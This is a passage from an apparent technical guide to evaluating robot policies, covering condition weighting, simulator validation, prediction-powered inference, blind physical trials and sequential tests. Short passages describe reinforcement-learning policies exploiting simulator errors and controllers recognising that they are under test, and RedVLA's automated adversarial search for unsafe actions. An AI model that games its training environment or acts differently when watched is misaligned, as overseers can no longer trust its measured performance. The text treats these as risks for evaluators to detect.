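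Errors in the estimated frequencies of working conditions carry over into the estimated success rate. In the corridor example from the first section, the robot succeeded on 95% of errands in clear corridors and 60% in crowded ones. Crowded corridors made up 60% of the ward's errands, so the overall success rate was 74%. If the observer had put that share at 50%, the estimate would have been 77.5%. The 3.5-point error equals the 10-point error in the share times 0.35, the difference between the two success rates. Checking 400 randomly chosen errands would give the crowded share a standard error of about 2.4 points, which adds less than 1 point of uncertainty to the estimated success rate.

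Which conditions occur together also matters. If a robot meets a crowd on 60% of its errands and dim light on 20%, it will meet both on 12% only if the two are independent. If the lights are dim only at night, when the corridors are empty, it will almost never meet both. One way to avoid this problem is to draw 100 past errands at random from the records and restage each one as closely as possible. This preserves the combinations without anyone having to calculate them. It works less well for rare conditions, which may not come up in 100 draws.

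For a factor that varies by degree, such as crowding, the evaluator has to choose which levels to test. It is sensible to base these on the observations, for instance by using a typical number of people in the corridor, a number exceeded on only one errand in ten, and the highest number seen. Each level then represents a share of the errands.

How far a test varies each factor can determine which factor looks important. Liao and colleagues tested a physical robot arm by moving the objects about 6 inches, the camera about 2.5 feet and the table 1 inch. They found that the arm's performance was most sensitive to object position, slightly less to camera viewpoint and least to table height. They note that a smaller shift in the objects might have suggested that position did not matter.

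### Holding out whole sites

If developers tune a policy on the same wards they later use for testing, the test shows how the robots perform on familiar wards. That is what the hospital needs to know if the robots will work only on those wards, provided the test errands are new. If it plans to send them to other wards, it needs to keep some wards out of training and tuning entirely. Holding out individual errands is not enough, because errands on the same ward share its doors, floors, lighting and staff.

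Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, published the results of a test in unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a policy called Helix 2.5, according to its founder, Adcock (2026). The robots had to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. None of the training data for these tasks came from the test homes.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes how Figure tested its robot in 30 homes. Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began, and an AI model checked, with human review, that none of them appeared in the data for the three jobs. Figure also fixed the scoring rules in advance. To pass the tidying job, the robot had to put all of 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking at most one minute per toy. There was no partial credit, and any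 human intervention for safety counted as a failure. Each job used one fixed version of the policy in every home, and Figure did not use the test results to choose that version.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A second policy had the same design and the same training for the three jobs, but no earlier training on Index, Figure's large collection of human behaviour data. It succeeded 9% of the time. Figure also says that Helix 2.5, with half as much job-specific data, did as well in the 30 new homes as its predecessor at a single site where Figure had collected training data.

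The difference between 9% and 56% is good evidence that the earlier training helped, since Figure changed nothing else and describes the evaluation as blind. The 56% is weaker evidence of how well the robot would work in people's homes. Figure ran the test itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review. Figure also chose the three jobs and the number of toys. The homes were rentals in one region, and the trials averaged 14 per home, so they provide less evidence about homes in general than trials in 420 different homes would. Gulf News adds that a household robot would have to work safely around children, pets and stairs. To predict how the robot would perform in homes, testers would need to find out how often households have each of these conditions and add them to the test.

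### Weighting the results and dividing up the trials

Once the trials are done, the evaluator calculates a success rate for each condition and weights it by that condition's share of the real work. If condition k has share q(k), true success rate s(k) and n(k) trials, and ŝ(k) is the success rate seen in those trials, then

estimated success = Σ q(k) · ŝ(k)

standard error = √( Σ q(k)² · s(k) · (1 − s(k)) / n(k) )

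The standard error is how far the estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the shares are correct.

Suppose the hospital can afford 100 trials. If it runs 90 in clear corridors and 10 in crowded ones, the weights remove the bias that produced the 91.5% in the original test, and the estimate will centre on 74%. But the standard error is

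√( 0.4² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 90 + 0.6² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 10 ) ≈ 9.3 points

Nearly all of this comes from the second term, because only ten trials cover the crowded corridors, which account for 60% of the work. With 40 trials in clear corridors and 60 in crowded ones, the standard error drops to about 4.0 points. The hospital would need about 535 trials to get the same precision with the 90/10 split.

The standard error is smallest when the number of trials in each condition is proportional to q(k) · √(s(k)(1 − s(k))), which puts more trials where the outcome is harder to predict. Here that means about 23 clear and 77 crowded trials, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The gain over copying the site's proportions is small and depends on guessing the success rates beforehand, so copying the proportions is a reasonable default. Drawing 100 errands at random and taking the plain average would give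 a standard error of 4.4 points.

Weighting cannot correct for a condition that the test left out. If broken lifts affect 2% of errands and no trial includes one, the true success rate could be up to 2 points away from the estimate in either direction. The evaluator can at least report that range.

### Choosing each trial in the light of earlier ones

With many factors, there are soon too many combinations to test. Liao and colleagues varied three factors, with 121 object positions on a table, three table heights and three camera viewpoints. After they removed arrangements that the arm could not reach or that made objects overlap, two of their tasks had 804 combinations each and a third had 723. They ran all 2,331 on a physical arm controlled by a version of π0, at about a minute each, or roughly 39 hours in total.

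They used these results to study active testing, in which a program picks each trial based on the earlier ones. It starts with 30 randomly chosen trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the robot's score for every untested combination, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The simplest rule is to test next wherever the uncertainty is greatest. A more refined rule, called BALD, picks the combination x with the largest value of

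H[y | x, D] − E[ H[y | x, ω] ]

Here y is the score, D the results so far, ω one version of the statistical model that fits those results, and H a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the score. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if one knew which version was right. The difference is large where the versions make confident predictions that disagree, so a trial there would help show which is right. If the outcome is simply erratic, both terms are large but their difference is small, and the program runs its trials elsewhere.

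With a budget of 100 trials, active testing usually matched random testing's best accuracy with 20 to 40 fewer trials. On a second measure, which also penalises overconfident or underconfident predictions, it usually needed 50 to 65 fewer. Random testing was still a strong competitor, and in this comparison it also used a statistical model.

These savings come from replaying recorded results. In a live test, the program might choose a different table height or camera position for every trial, and the time spent making those changes could offset some of the savings. The researchers also treated the robot's behaviour as repeatable, because it was consistent when they reran the same arrangement. On a ward, where people move about, the same errand can turn out differently each time.

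An evaluator who uses active testing should average the model's predictions for all combinations of conditions, weighting each by how often that combination occurs at the site. A plain average of the trials is unsuitable because the program selects particular conditions to test. Liao and colleagues treated all combinations as equally important because they aimed to predict scores across the whole grid. One of the rules they tried accepts different weights, so an evaluator could enter the site's frequencies to make the program focus more on common conditions.

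### Searching for failures

Drawing test errands in the same proportions as they occur at the site gives a good estimate of average behaviour but can easily miss rare dangers. Suppose a drip stand is just inside the doorway on 0.2% of errands, and the robots knock it over nine times out of ten. A random sample of 100 errands would have an 82% chance of including no errands with a drip stand in the way. Yet at 4,000 errands a day, the fleet would encounter about eight such stands and knock over about seven.

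An evaluator has to search for dangers of this kind. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates such a search on LIBERO tasks. It adds one hazard to an otherwise ordinary scene, keeps the task possible and the instruction unchanged, and adjusts the scene until the policy does something unsafe. The six VLAs tested behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of episodes on average, with OpenVLA the lowest and π0.5 the highest. Most of the unsafe behaviour occurred while the robot was carrying out its task, so the search was not just making the policies malfunction. OpenVLA was also weaker than π0.5 at ordinary tasks, which probably explains part of its lower rate, since some of the unsafe acts required the robot to complete several steps first.

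Like an unsafe-action rate, these rates come from episodes that all contain a hazard. But the method chose and adjusted those hazards to cause trouble, so the rates do not predict how often a robot would act unsafely around the hazards it meets at work. The rates also depend on how long and how well the program searches, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety.

The two kinds of testing work best together, with their results recorded separately. When a search turns up a danger such as the drip stand, the evaluator can go back to the wards, count how often it occurs, and run a fixed set of trials with the stand where staff leave it. Multiplying the number of occurrences per day by the accident rate in the trials gives an expected number of accidents per day. Zhang and colleagues also used their unsafe episodes to train a monitor that steps in when a policy is about to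 act unsafely. It cut the rate of unsafe behaviour by up to 59.5%, with a modest loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

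## Using simulated tests and checking them against reality

A simulator can run thousands of errands, far more than the hospital could stage physically, without occupying a robot or a corridor. It can also repeat any errand from exactly the same starting point. Tests that would be dangerous on a real ward, such as errands in which the robot is likely to knock over a drip stand, are harmless in simulation. However, a simulated success rate can be wrong even when the mix of conditions is right, because the robot may behave differently in the simulator than it would in the same conditions on the ward. The evaluator therefore has to check the simulated rate against physical trials.

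### Three kinds of simulator

Engineers can build a scene by hand for a physics engine, a program that calculates motion and contact from the shapes, masses and friction of objects. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of such scenes that copies the standard test set-ups of two real robots. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed nearly the same path as the real one. To match how the real scene looked, they placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

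Making a simulation look more realistic can widen the gap between simulated and real results if some parts of the scene still don't match reality. In tests of three policies on drawer tasks, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 27 percentage points without any visual matching. Using a photographic background alone cut the difference to 20 points. Matching the drawer as well, but not the arm, raised it to 25, and matching everything reduced it to 14. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the scene confuse the policies.

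A scene can also be built from video of a real place. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues start with two to five minutes of footage. Their system, PolaRiS, represents the scene as many small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, and can draw it from any angle. It also extracts solid surfaces from the discs for a physics engine. A separate model generates the movable objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and is usually ready within an hour, so a hospital could make one for each ward. Because the whole scene is three-dimensional, PolaRiS can also supply images from a camera on the robot's wrist. Most current VLAs need such images, and SIMPLER can't provide them because its flat background works only with fixed cameras.

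Both systems handle rigid objects best. Jain and colleagues say current simulators model soft objects and complex contact poorly, so a ward robot's linen would be harder to simulate than its medicine boxes. Neither validation included people walking about.

The third option is a learned video model, a world model that generates the camera images the robot would see. It needs no hand-made shapes or friction values, and it could in principle learn how linen moves from recordings of linen. But it can generate events that wouldn't happen in reality. Its videos also don't provide exact object positions, so a person or another model has to judge whether the robot succeeded.

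### Running the same policies in both worlds

To validate a simulator, the evaluator runs several policies on the same tasks in simulation and on physical robots, then compares the two sets of scores. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated one, with R̄ and S̄ as the averages over all N policies. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² )

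Pearson's r is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses. A simulator can rank every policy correctly and still get a low r because the relationship is curved. If all the policies are about equally good, small chance differences in the real trials can change r drastically.

They therefore proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which depends on how much each ranking mistake matters:

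violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

The score is the average of each policy's worst ranking mistake, where the size of a mistake is the difference in real success between the two policies ranked in the wrong order. Lower is better, and 0 means the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

Suppose the hospital is choosing between three policies, A, B and C. Their real success rates are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and their simulated rates are 0.7, 0.75 and 0.3. The correlation is about 0.69. The simulator wrongly ranks B above A, although A's real success rate is 0.2 higher. The worst violation is therefore 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. If A's real success rate had been 0.61, the ranking would still have been wrong, but the MMRV would have been under 0.01 because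 B would have succeeded almost as often as A.

Three policies are too few to validate a simulator. If the real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of 0.69 or more would still occur about a quarter of the time. *H2RBench* (2026), a more recent simulated benchmark, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. It reports both of these measures along with the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. In the hospital example, the Spearman correlation is 0.5 whether the two misranked policies differ by 20 points or by one.

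### How well simulators have predicted real results

Li and colleagues tested six policies on one of the robots, in tasks such as picking up a drink can and opening a drawer. SIMPLER's average correlation with the real results was 0.92 and its MMRV was 0.056. They also tried a simpler check without a simulator, measuring how closely each policy's commands matched those in recorded demonstrations. That gave a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. *AutoEval* (2025), a study of automated testing on physical robots, even found that policies that did better on this check tended to do worse on the robot.

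SIMPLER also predicted some effects of changed conditions. Success fell by 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation when the table was an unfamiliar solid colour, and by 25% and 24% when it was patterned. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and RT-1-X was less so. Li and colleagues tested this prediction by covering the real arm in gift wrap. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero and RT-1-X's from 76% to 52%. These results match the prediction in relative terms, since Octo-Base lost all of its ability and RT-1-X about a third, but the two falls were similar in percentage points.

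These were the policies of 2024, and Jain and colleagues report that SIMPLER correlates less well with the real performance of newer ones. To validate PolaRiS, they reconstructed six real scenes and tested five VLAs in each, with 20 physical trials and 50 simulated trials per policy. They scored each trial from 0 to 1 by how far the robot got with the task. The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.83. Jain, Zhang and colleagues' preprint, *PolaRiS* (2025), had reported 0.9 with four of the five policies, so the figure should not be treated as a fixed property of the simulator. LIBERO did much worse in the same comparison, because nearly all of the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although they ranged from weak to strong on the physical robot.

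The simulated trials in PolaRiS test a modified copy of each policy, which is acceptable for researchers comparing designs but a drawback for anyone, such as a hospital, who must approve a particular robot. Before these trials, Jain and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each policy on a mixture containing 10% simulated demonstrations, taken from 15 other scenes. They ran the physical trials with the original policies. Without the fine-tuning, the simulated scores could not rank the policies reliably.

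An experiment in the preprint helps explain why the fine-tuning was necessary. When the researchers gave one policy real camera images but moved the arm as the simulator predicted, performance did not drop. When they gave it simulated images and let the real arm move normally, performance dropped by about 25% across three tasks. The simulated images were therefore the main problem, at least for this policy and these tasks. Errors in the physics may matter more when a robot has to squeeze past a bed or push a heavy door.

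X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader benchmark of 44 tasks in 10 categories, including memory, tool use and work with two arms. The company, which builds its own robots, tuned the simulated arms until their movements matched those of the real arms to within millimetres when given the same commands. It reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores "on a model trained only on real data". This wording suggests the correlation compares one model's scores across different tasks. If so, it is evidence that simulated scores can be used to tell hard tasks from easy ones, but not that they can be used to choose the better of two policies.

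X2Real also varies the scenes, objects and instructions, and it keeps the test scenes separate from those used for training data. In simulation, the best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of episodes under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones, a coverage gap of almost 20 points.

The evidence for learned video models is weaker. Jain and colleagues ran their policies in Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, and had people score the generated videos. The videos often showed made-up events when the robot touched an object, which made scoring difficult and led to clear mistakes in the ranking. The MMRV was 0.23, which means that each policy's worst misranking was, on average, against a policy whose real score differed by 23 points. They add that video models have given promising results in narrower settings, including in work by Google's Gemini Robotics team with the Veo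 video model. A hospital would have to validate a video model on its own errands before using it.

### A correct ranking with the wrong success rates

A high correlation does not make the success rates themselves accurate. SIMPLER's results for opening a drawer show this clearly:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 81.5% | 60.1% | −21.4 |
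| RT-1, 15% of training | 70.4% | 46.3% | −24.1 |
| RT-1-X | 51.9% | 29.6% | −22.3 |
| RT-2-X | 33.3% | 15.7% | −17.6 |
| Octo-Base | 14.8% | 0.9% | −13.9 |

A sixth policy, from the start of RT-1's training, never succeeded in simulation or on the physical robot, though operators stopped the physical test after two trials because the policy might have damaged the robot. Over all six policies, the correlation is 0.983 and the MMRV is zero. A buyer who required 70% success would still have rejected the two best policies based on their simulated scores, although both met the requirement in reality.

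Simulation can also overestimate success. When the second robot had to put an aubergine in a basket, Octo-Base succeeded 43% of the time in simulation and 23% in reality. No standard correction can therefore convert simulated rates into real ones. The error also depends on the policy, and *AutoEval* describes one that did very poorly in SIMPLER on a similar task but often succeeded on the physical robot. Jain and colleagues say that PolaRiS, too, has much room for improvement in matching absolute performance.

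A simulator only has to rank policies correctly to help an evaluator choose between them. To decide whether a policy is good enough, the evaluator needs an accurate estimate of its success rate, and therefore has to measure the simulator's error on that policy.

### Correcting the simulated rate with real trials

A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Here, the predictions are simulated outcomes. The evaluator simulates N errands drawn from the ward's mix of conditions. Then the evaluator draws n more errands from the same mix and runs each one twice, once on the physical robot and once in simulation with the same starting conditions. The estimate is

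real success ≈ (average simulated success over N errands) + (average of real minus simulated over n pairs)

with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose the ward robots succeed in 80% of 10,000 simulated errands. In 100 paired errands, they succeed 84 times in simulation and 72 times in reality, so the average difference is −0.12. The estimate is then 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

The physical trials alone would have given 72%. The combined estimate is lower because the simulated robots did better on these 100 errands (84%) than on the 10,000 (80%), which suggests that the 100 happened to be slightly easier than usual.

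How much precision this adds depends on how often the two outcomes of a pair agree. The standard error is

√( V(simulated) / N + V(real − simulated) / n )

where V is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies from one errand to the next. Say that in 16 of the pairs only the simulated robot succeeded, and in 4 only the real one did. The standard error is then about 4.3 points, barely better than the 4.5 points from the 100 physical trials alone. If the outcomes had differed in only 12 pairs, always because the real robot failed, it would have been about 3.3 points. To match that without a simulator, the hospital would need nearly 190 physical trials. If the outcomes in each pair had been unrelated, the standard error would have been 5.8 points and the simulator would have made the estimate worse.

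A refinement avoids most of this risk by giving the simulator a weight, λ, based on how well it predicts individual outcomes:

real success ≈ (average real success over n) + λ · (average simulated success over N − average simulated success over n)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With the 16 and 4 disagreements, the best weight is a little over 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 70% with a standard error of 4.0 points. With enough pairs to estimate the weight well, the result should be at least as precise as the physical trials alone.

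The method does not assume that the simulator is accurate, but it does make other assumptions:

- The paired errands have to come from the same mix of conditions as the simulated ones, and that mix has to match the ward's. Suppose the simulator overstates success by 5 points in clear corridors and 20 in crowded ones. In the ward's mix of 40% clear and 60% crowded, the right correction is 14 points. Pairs drawn from the original test's 90/10 mix would give a correction of only 6.5.
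- The policy, the simulator and the scoring rule have to stay fixed. An engineer who tunes the simulator until it matches the 100 pairs, and then uses the same pairs to measure its error, will find too small an error. Tuning needs its own set of trials.
- The standard error also assumes that the pairs are independent. A hundred pairs from one afternoon in one corridor provide less information than the formula implies.

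The correction is also an average, so it helps little with rare dangers such as the drip stand in the doorway. The evaluator needs a separate set of pairs with the stand in place to check whether the simulator predicts the collision.

The correction also does not remove the recognition gap. If there is tape on the floor and a supervisor with a tablet during the physical test in each pair, the estimate describes how the robots perform when signs of a test are present. The simulated test may have a similar problem if a language-model controller identifies its surroundings as simulated.

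### Policies trained inside the simulator

The policies in the SIMPLER study learned from real data, so they could not adapt to the simulator's mistakes. Those in the PolaRiS study trained only briefly on simulated demonstrations, by imitation. RL inside a simulator can teach a policy to exploit such mistakes. This happened with the learned simulators of the ANYmal robot, and Li and colleagues mention the same danger in earlier work on robot navigation. A correlation of 0.9 among ordinary policies is therefore weak evidence about a policy that has spent millions of steps in the simulator.

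A correction measured before RL can be badly wrong afterwards. Suppose further training in the simulator raises the ward robots' simulated success from 80% to 95%. With the old correction of −0.12, the predicted real success rate would be 83%. But if the whole gain came from exploiting the simulator, real success would still be 68%, and the right correction would be −0.27. The hospital can distinguish these cases only by using new pairs with the new policy, so it should require them after every round of training in the simulator.

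Another useful check is to run the policy in a second simulator that was not used to train it. Li and colleagues repeated two of their tasks in a different physics engine and again found good agreement with the real results, so for simple rigid objects a sound policy should not depend much on the engine. If an RL-trained policy does far worse in the second engine, it has probably learned to rely on the first engine's errors. Equal performance is some reassurance, but two engines can share the same simplification.

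## Running physical trials and deciding how many are enough

The hospital needs physical trials to check its simulator, however good the simulator is, and each trial takes up a robot, a corridor and somebody's time. Suppose the hospital is choosing between its robots' current policy and an update, and everyone involved knows about the trial. If the update does better, the reason may be the policy, a quieter corridor, a helpful operator or luck. Good procedure deals with differences in corridors and operators, but the hospital also needs to run enough trials to rule out luck.

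### Running a blind, randomised trial

The evaluator begins by fixing the starting conditions for each errand, such as the positions of the robot, its load and any obstacles. These can affect the success rate more than the choice of policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting arrangements, and the policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. If one policy had started mainly from the easy arrangements and the other mainly from the hard ones, the first would have looked far better only because of its easier starts.

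Toyota Research Institute (TRI) uses pictures to recreate scenes, because written descriptions are rarely precise enough. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen that lays an image of the intended scene over the live camera view, so that the operator can move the objects until the two match. The study used about 1,800 physical trials to compare policies trained on demonstrations of hundreds of tasks with policies trained on only one. All of these policies learned by imitation, but the same procedure works for policies trained by RL.

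Evaluators also have to write the success criteria before the first trial, or the scorers may bend them to fit what they see. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and somebody else score the trials, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording. The criteria should include a time limit. In the TRI study, policies turned a mug upright more often on physical robots than in simulation. The simulator cut off each attempt after a fixed time, while the operators of the physical robots decided when to stop. When Barreiros and colleagues applied the simulator's limit to the recordings of the physical trials, the success rate dropped to a level similar to that in simulation.

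Scoring partial progress means writing a list of yes-or-no milestones, such as "the robot picked up the box", and recording the share that the robot reaches. This can show differences that don't appear in the success rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the other in 14. Six of the first policy's seven failures involved missing the bar or dropping it. The second policy picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else. If a hospital robot delivering medicine failed in these ways, the first kind of failure could leave the medicine in the pharmacy, while the second could leave it in the wrong room.

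Barreiros and colleagues grouped their trials into bundles. In each bundle, the operator ran every policy once from the same starting arrangement, in random order, and reset the scene after each run. If the hospital instead ran the old policy on Monday and the update on Tuesday, an unusually quiet Tuesday would make the update look better. Always running the old policy first would also be a mistake, because the update would always start with a lower battery.

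The operators also did not know which policy was running. An operator who hopes the update will do better may place the tray more conveniently, wait longer before stepping in, or count a doubtful delivery as a success. Software can prevent this by choosing the policy and showing the operator only a trial number. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that the people who recorded a robot's demonstrations should not run its trials, because they know how to set up a scene so that the robot succeeds. If the hospital has only one policy to test, it can mix in runs of an older one so that the operator still doesn't know which is running.

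This blinding applies only to the people, so it does nothing about the recognition gap.

The log should include every trial the operator starts, every intervention, and every reset with the reason for it. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 trials and fails in 10, and the operator abandons the other 10 because of "technical problems". The success rate is 80% if the abandoned trials count as failures and 89% if the evaluator drops them. The hospital should decide before the trials how to count abandoned ones, bearing in mind that for the ward's staff, a robot that freezes in a corridor has failed.

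Scorers make mistakes even with clear criteria. At TRI, a separate group rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials. They disagreed with the original scorers about success in 2.3% of cases and about individual milestones in 6.3%. That is accurate enough to compare policies whose success rates differ by 20 points, but not to measure a failure rate of 1%.

TRI still uses these methods. In *The Gaussian Is Enough*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied policies that usually generate an action by refining random noise. They tested whether starting from a rough guess at the right action would help when fine-tuning large pretrained policies. They had good reason to expect it would, because earlier work had found that it helped policies that learned from scratch. In 1,250 blind physical trials and over 100,000 simulated ones, the rough guesses generally did no better than noise, and sometimes did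 worse.

### RoboArena: letting evaluators choose the tasks

A trial with carefully matched scenes covers only the scenes that its organisers thought of. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, tried the opposite approach. They let evaluators at seven academic institutions test policies on whatever tasks they liked, using the same model of robot arm on a movable table. Each comparison works as follows:

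1. An evaluator asks a central server for a comparison. The server picks two policies at random and sends network addresses that do not reveal which policies they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The evaluator runs both policies, one after the other, restoring the scene as closely as possible in between.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one did better, and explains why.
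5. The server stores the scores and recordings and combines all the comparisons into a ranking.

The scene has to stay the same only within a comparison, so no laboratory has to copy another's lighting or furniture.

To get a ranking from these preferences, one can use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

A difference in ability of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. The model does not account for the task, although two policies can be hard to tell apart on a very easy or very hard one. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model with groups of tasks that differ in difficulty and suit some policies better than others. Their program infers these groups from the preferences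 alone.

RoboArena's evaluators made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 episodes. Ranking the policies by their average progress in these episodes provided a reference. The rankings from the paired comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy, and they were already good after about 100 comparisons. However, the reference came from tasks that RoboArena's evaluators had chosen, which gave RoboArena an advantage. The result mainly shows that 17 tasks are too few to represent the evaluators' broad mix of tasks.

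Preferences also reflected differences that the scores missed. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. However, each evaluator decides what counts as better, and someone who would work with the robot, such as a nurse, might prefer the slower one.

When evaluators choose their own tasks, it is hard to find out why a policy fails. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design is poorly suited to changing one condition at a time, such as the camera angle. They also have not studied what happens if evaluators try to distort the results. Evaluators tend to pick tasks that interest them, so their choices don't show how often each kind of task would come up at work. A hospital could still use blind paired comparisons at many sites if it drew the errands from its own records.

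Automated stations like those studied in *AutoEval* are another way to run more trials. They need a program that judges success and a reliable way to put the objects back after each trial. They can run all night, and there is no operator to favour one policy. But the program can misjudge a trial, just as a reward model can when it confuses two drawers, and in 2024 Kress-Gazit and colleagues did not yet consider automatic scoring reliable on physical robots. A person should at least check a random sample of the recordings.

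### What a small number of trials can support

In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' pancake task, policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%). An interval estimate gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The simplest one, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, goes above 100% for policy A. The Wilson interval avoids this. If p̂ is the observed success rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

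( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

This gives 61% to 94% for A and 41% to 83% for B. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, if the trials are independent.

The two intervals overlap, but that does not settle whether A is better. As Barreiros and colleagues point out, intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison finds a clear difference. Kress-Gazit and colleagues make the direct comparison with Bayesian statistics. They begin by treating all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the probability density of a true rate p is then proportional to

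p^s · (1 − p)^f

An evaluator can compare the two policies by repeatedly drawing a random rate from each policy's curve and counting how often B's rate is higher. This happens in 11% of the draws, so there is an 89% chance that A is really better in these test conditions.

Whether 89% is enough depends on the decision. If the two policies cost the same and are equally safe, the hospital should choose A. If switching to A means retraining the staff, it may want more evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials as well as the success rates. If A had succeeded in 5 of 6 trials and B in 6 of 9, each policy's success rate would be nearly unchanged, but the chance that B is better would be about 28%. With 150 successes in 180 trials for A and 110 in 170 for B, that chance would be close to zero.

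The hospital can work out in advance how many trials it needs to estimate a single success rate. The margin of error is roughly 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of trials. For a robot that succeeds 74% of the time, about 74 trials give a margin of 10 percentage points, and about 300 give a margin of 5. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. The TRI study ran 50 physical trials per policy on each task, which gives a margin of about 14 points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

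Barreiros and colleagues were more interested in the differences between policies than in the success rates themselves. They made tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, because two policies that both succeed almost every time are difficult to tell apart. A hospital that only needs to choose between policies can also test them on hard errands.

### Stopping early without inflating the result

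Running trials until the result looks good, and then stopping, makes a false positive more likely. Suppose two policies are equally good and the evaluator uses a conventional test that wrongly declares a difference 5% of the time. If the evaluator checks ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 19%, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak that further trials might have evened out.

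Fixing the number of trials in advance solves the problem, but it can waste trials when one policy is obviously better. A sequential test allows the evaluator to check after every trial by demanding stronger evidence throughout. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose one called N-SCORE. It keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials,

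new X = old X · ( 1 + ξ · (r_new − r_old) )

where r_new and r_old are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the test reacts. The evaluator declares the new policy better once X reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable error rate. For α = 5%, that means 20.

One can think of X as a gambler's money. If the new policy is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game goes on. That holds even if the evaluator changes ξ between bets, as long as they set it before seeing the next result. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. X therefore passes 20 after eight wins without a loss (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), or after ten wins if there is one loss.

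Snyder and colleagues replayed the TRI results to see when sequential tests would have stopped. They analysed success-or-failure results with STEP, an earlier method that needed the fewest trials on that kind of data, and partial progress with N-SCORE.

| | Fixed number of trials | Sequential, success or failure | Sequential, partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trials, five tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |
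| Physical tasks with a decision | – | 2 | 4 |
| Simulated trials, five tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Simulated tasks with a decision | – | 4 | 4 |

The headline saving of 70% comes from the simulated trials, and N-SCORE saved 43% of the physical ones. Scoring partial progress helps because a policy that nearly finishes a task scores higher than one that never moves. But a robot that reaches more milestones does not necessarily deliver more medicine, so the hospital should choose milestones it cares about. A test that stops after a dozen pairs also gives only a rough estimate of how much better the new policy is, and that estimate tends to be too high.

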